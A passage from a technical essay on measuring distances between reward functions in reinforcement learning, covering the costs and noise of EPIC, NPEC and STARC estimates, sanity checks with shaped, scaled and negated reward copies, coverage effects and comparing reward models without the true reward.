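| EPIC, batches of 4,096 | 3 | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, batches of 32,768 | 30 | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| ERC | – | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
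| NPEC | 3 | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |
| Training a policy on each reward | 3 | 4.1 hours | – |

The main text of the paper gives 31 hours for NPEC. The times in the table come from an otherwise idle machine, which may explain the difference. Either way, NPEC took longer than the policy training it was supposed to replace. The precise version of EPIC saved only about half the time, but PointMass is a very easy task, where a policy trains in 16 minutes. The rough version is more impressive because it needs 8,192 environment steps, compared with a million to train one policy.

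Small implementation choices can affect the estimated distance as much as batch size does. For example, the SRRD experiments removed duplicates from every batch to reduce sampling bias. This changes almost nothing in a continuous environment, where exact duplicates are rare. But in the three-option example, removing duplicates from a sample with 1% of option c would weight all three options equally and raise the EPIC distance from 0.37 to 0.91.

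### Sampling STARC

STARC, a family of distances for a known environment, needs a value function for each reward. Skalse and colleagues left the minimal canonicalization out of their experiments because it was too expensive to compute. For large environments they recommend value-adjusted levelling, which works as follows:

1. Choose a policy, such as one that acts at random, and keep it fixed.
2. For each reward, train a neural network to predict V(s), the return from following that policy from state s.
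3. Draw states and actions. For each pair, sample next states S′ from the environment and average R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′).
4. Divide each reward's canonical values by their root mean square.
5. Take the root mean square of the difference between the two lists.

The result lies between 0 and 2, so halving it gives the 0-to-1 scale of the standard STARC distance. Averages over a sample can replace sums over all transitions because the number of transitions cancels in the division. The procedure therefore also works in continuous environments, though the regret theorems assume finite ones.

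The third step is harder if the environment is random, because averaging over next states means trying the same action from the same state several times. This requires a simulator that can return to that state. With only one next state per action, the estimate still removes shaping but not next-state redistribution. A designer without such a simulator could train another network to predict the average from the state and action.

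*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* calls the second step somewhat contradictory. Comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid the heavy computation of policy training, but learning a value function is also iterative and can take about as much computation.

The procedure of Skalse and colleagues requires a fixed policy. One set of trajectories can therefore be used for every reward, because the reward doesn't affect how the policy acts. Policy training, by contrast, has to keep collecting new experience as the policy improves and start again for each reward. The fixed policy can also be one that people already trust, which matters in health care or driving, where letting a partly trained policy act may be dangerous.

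The objection is still a good one for a single pair of rewards. In a small environment, one round of updates for a fixed policy takes almost as much computation as one round of value iteration, and both need hundreds of rounds when γ is 0.99. Comparing many rewards at once does save computation, however. Skalse and colleagues say that STARC metrics take little computation, but they give no running times that would show whether this is true in large environments.

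### The Reacher test

The computation required is the smaller problem. Skalse and colleagues tried the sampling procedure on Reacher, a task in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target. The true reward penalizes large actions and distance from the target. They estimated the distance between this reward and four others.

| Reward | Estimated distance | Exact distance | Cosine implied by the estimate |
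|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus random shaping | 0.897 | 0 | 0.60 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | 1.257 | unknown, presumably small | 0.21 |
| Random linear function | 1.378 | about 1.41 if perpendicular | 0.05 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.706 | 2 | −0.46 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but their values are far off. A reward that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does gets a distance of 0.897.

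Noise makes any two rewards look more nearly perpendicular, which would explain why the estimated distance is too high for the shaped reward and too low for the negated reward. Suppose each list of canonical values is a signal with a root mean square of 1 plus independent noise with a root mean square of σ. The noise makes both lists longer but adds nothing, on average, to their dot product. The cosine between them is therefore divided by 1 + σ², and the distance moves toward √2 (about 1.41) from either side. Skalse and colleagues suggest instead that all noise counts as positive because the estimate adds up absolute values, but this explains only the error for the shaped reward.

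For the shaped reward, the cosine fell from 1 to 0.60, which corresponds to noise with σ = 0.82. The same noise would lower the negated reward's distance from 2 to 1.79, fairly close to the estimate of 1.706.

Noise almost as large as the signal is to be expected, because the formula subtracts large, nearly equal numbers. If the reward is about −0.2 on every step and γ is 0.99, the values are about −20. A 1% error in a value is then 0.2, as large as the reward for a whole step, and one action in a short time step usually makes much less difference than that. Errors that are similar in s and s′ mostly cancel, but the rest stay in the result.

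Averaging several value networks improves the estimate, but slowly. If their errors are independent, averaging 10 networks for each reward would lower the estimate for the shaped reward from 0.90 to 0.36, and averaging 100 would lower it to 0.12.

Skalse and colleagues argue that the inflated numbers are not a fundamental problem for ranking rewards. This is right if all the rewards are equally noisy, since every cosine then shrinks by the same factor, but unequal noise can reverse the ranking. Suppose one candidate has a true cosine of 0.9 and a noise variance equal to its signal variance, while another has a true cosine of 0.7 and a noise variance one tenth of its signal variance. Ignoring noise in the true reward, which affects both equally, their estimated cosines are 0.64 and 0.67.

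EPIC avoids this problem for equivalent rewards because it uses the same second batch for both. A similar approach should work for STARC, though nobody seems to have tested it. One could run the fixed policy several times from s and from each sampled s′ and score the same runs with both rewards, instead of training separate networks. Shaping would then cancel almost exactly in long runs, and the distance to the negated reward would be exactly 2. However, with γ = 0.99, a run needs about 460 steps before the leftover shaping falls to 1%. Ten runs from each of s and s′ for 1,000 transitions would take 9.2 million steps, though the same steps could be used to score any number of rewards.

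### Checks on an estimate

The Reacher result is useful mainly because Skalse and colleagues included rewards whose distances they knew. Anyone can do the same with any reward function, even a learned one, by comparing it with altered copies.

| Copy | Correct EPIC distance | Correct STARC distance (0 to 2) | Likely cause of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with a new second batch or value network | 0 | 0 | Too few samples, or noisy values |
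| Shaped | 0 | 0 | Wrong discount factor, missing transitions, or inaccurate values |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0 | 0 | Network training that depends on the reward's scale |
| Negated | 1 | 2 | Noise |
| With a false goal added | Clearly above 0 | Clearly above 0 | Coverage that misses the false goal |

For EPIC, the shaped copy mostly tests the code, since shaping cancels for any batch size. For STARC, the shaped copy also tests the value networks, and its estimated distance shows roughly how large a distance can come from noise alone. An estimate of 0.9 for a new reward would mean little if the shaped copy also got 0.9.

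The first four rows can all give the expected results on useless data. For example, Gleave and colleagues ran a test that confined a policy to a tiny square without the goal. On that data, a shaped copy would still be at distance 0 and a negated copy at distance 1. Only an added error, like the false goal in Mirage, tests whether the sample includes the places that matter.

**Varying the coverage** is a partial substitute when nobody knows where the errors might be. Gleave and colleagues also measured the PointMaze rewards on deliberately bad samples. The table gives the EPIC distances of three of these rewards from the true reward.

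| Sample | Regression | Preferences | Adversarial, state only | Adversarial, state and action | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random policy's states, actions and next states, drawn independently | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.573 | 0.771 | 0.042 |
| Randomly generated states and actions | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.541 | 0.628 | 0.00006 |
| A policy that goes to the wrong corner | 0.206 | 0.349 | 0.710 | 0.669 | 0.00005 |

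The two good learned rewards have smaller distances than the two bad ones in every row, but the regression reward's distance varies by a factor of three. A fixed cutoff, such as accepting every reward below 0.3, would therefore give different answers depending on the sample. Mirage, which produces terrible policies, has the smallest distance in all three rows. A distance that changes with the coverage is a warning, but a distance may also stay small because all the samples miss the same error.

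When a distance does change, it helps to see which transitions are responsible. If both lists of canonical values are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, the squared EPIC distance is a quarter of the average squared difference between them, so each transition contributes a definite share. In the three-option example, with the options in the same proportions as in the data, c makes up only 1% of the sample but accounts for 98% of the squared distance, so a designer who sorted the transitions by their share would find the error immediately.

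**Intervals** show how much the estimate depends on the particular sample. Gleave and colleagues repeated the EPIC estimate with 30 random seeds and used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the results with replacement and records how much their average varies. The rough 17-second version used only three seeds. A simple bootstrap interval from three results runs from the lowest to the highest, so it misses the true median whenever all three fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time if they are independent. Thirty seeds would take about three minutes, so there is little reason to use fewer.

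Drawing fresh samples is also better than bootstrapping one sample. If 100 draws in the three-option example happen to miss c, the estimated distance is 0, and every bootstrap resample of those draws also gives 0. Among 30 fresh samples of 100 draws, about 11 would miss c and the others would give much larger distances, which would reveal the problem. An error that occurs once in 100,000 transitions would probably be missing from all 30 samples.

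These intervals apply to a single trained reward model. Another training run on the same data could produce a model with a quite different distance, so comparing two *methods* of learning rewards requires several models from each.

### Comparing rewards without the true reward

Computing any of these distances from the true reward requires access to that reward, and EPIC requires evaluating it on many transitions. If people supply the true reward by judging transitions, EPIC would need about 10,000 judgments even with batches of 100, and many of those judgments would be about impossible transitions.

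One option is to fit a stand-in for the true reward once, using a limited number of judgments, and measure each candidate's distance from it. Suppose the stand-in is within ε of the true reward. If two candidates' measured distances differ by more than 2ε, the triangle inequality guarantees that the one closer to the stand-in is also closer to the true reward. It does not guarantee this for smaller differences.

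A stand-in must be very close to the true reward to rank similar candidates reliably. If its canonical rewards have a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, its distance ε from the true reward is 0.16, so it guarantees the order of two candidates only when their distances from it differ by more than 0.32. In PointMaze under random coverage, the regression reward had a distance of 0.036. Used as a stand-in, it could reliably separate the preference reward from the adversarial ones, but not two candidates whose distances differed by less than 0.07. All the distances must also use the same coverage distribution, and the designer can only estimate ε, by checking the stand-in against judgments not used to fit it.

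The other option is to look for agreement among independently trained reward models, but this doesn't reveal errors they all share. Suppose the true reward, an error shared by all the models, and each model's own error are independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.1 respectively. Ignoring shaping, the models are 0.15 from one another but 0.39 from the true reward. If the models had only independent errors and were still 0.15 apart, each would be 0.11 from the true reward. The designer can't distinguish these cases from the distances among the models.

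Models that differ only in their random seeds are especially likely to share errors. Agreement between models is more convincing when they use different judges, kinds of feedback and sources of behavior.

Disagreement between reward models is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models are a distance d apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is d/2 or more from the true reward, even if they share some errors. A designer who can collect a few more human judgments could use some of them on the transitions where the models disagree most. It would be best to use the rest on transitions from a policy trained on one of the models, to look for errors that the models share.
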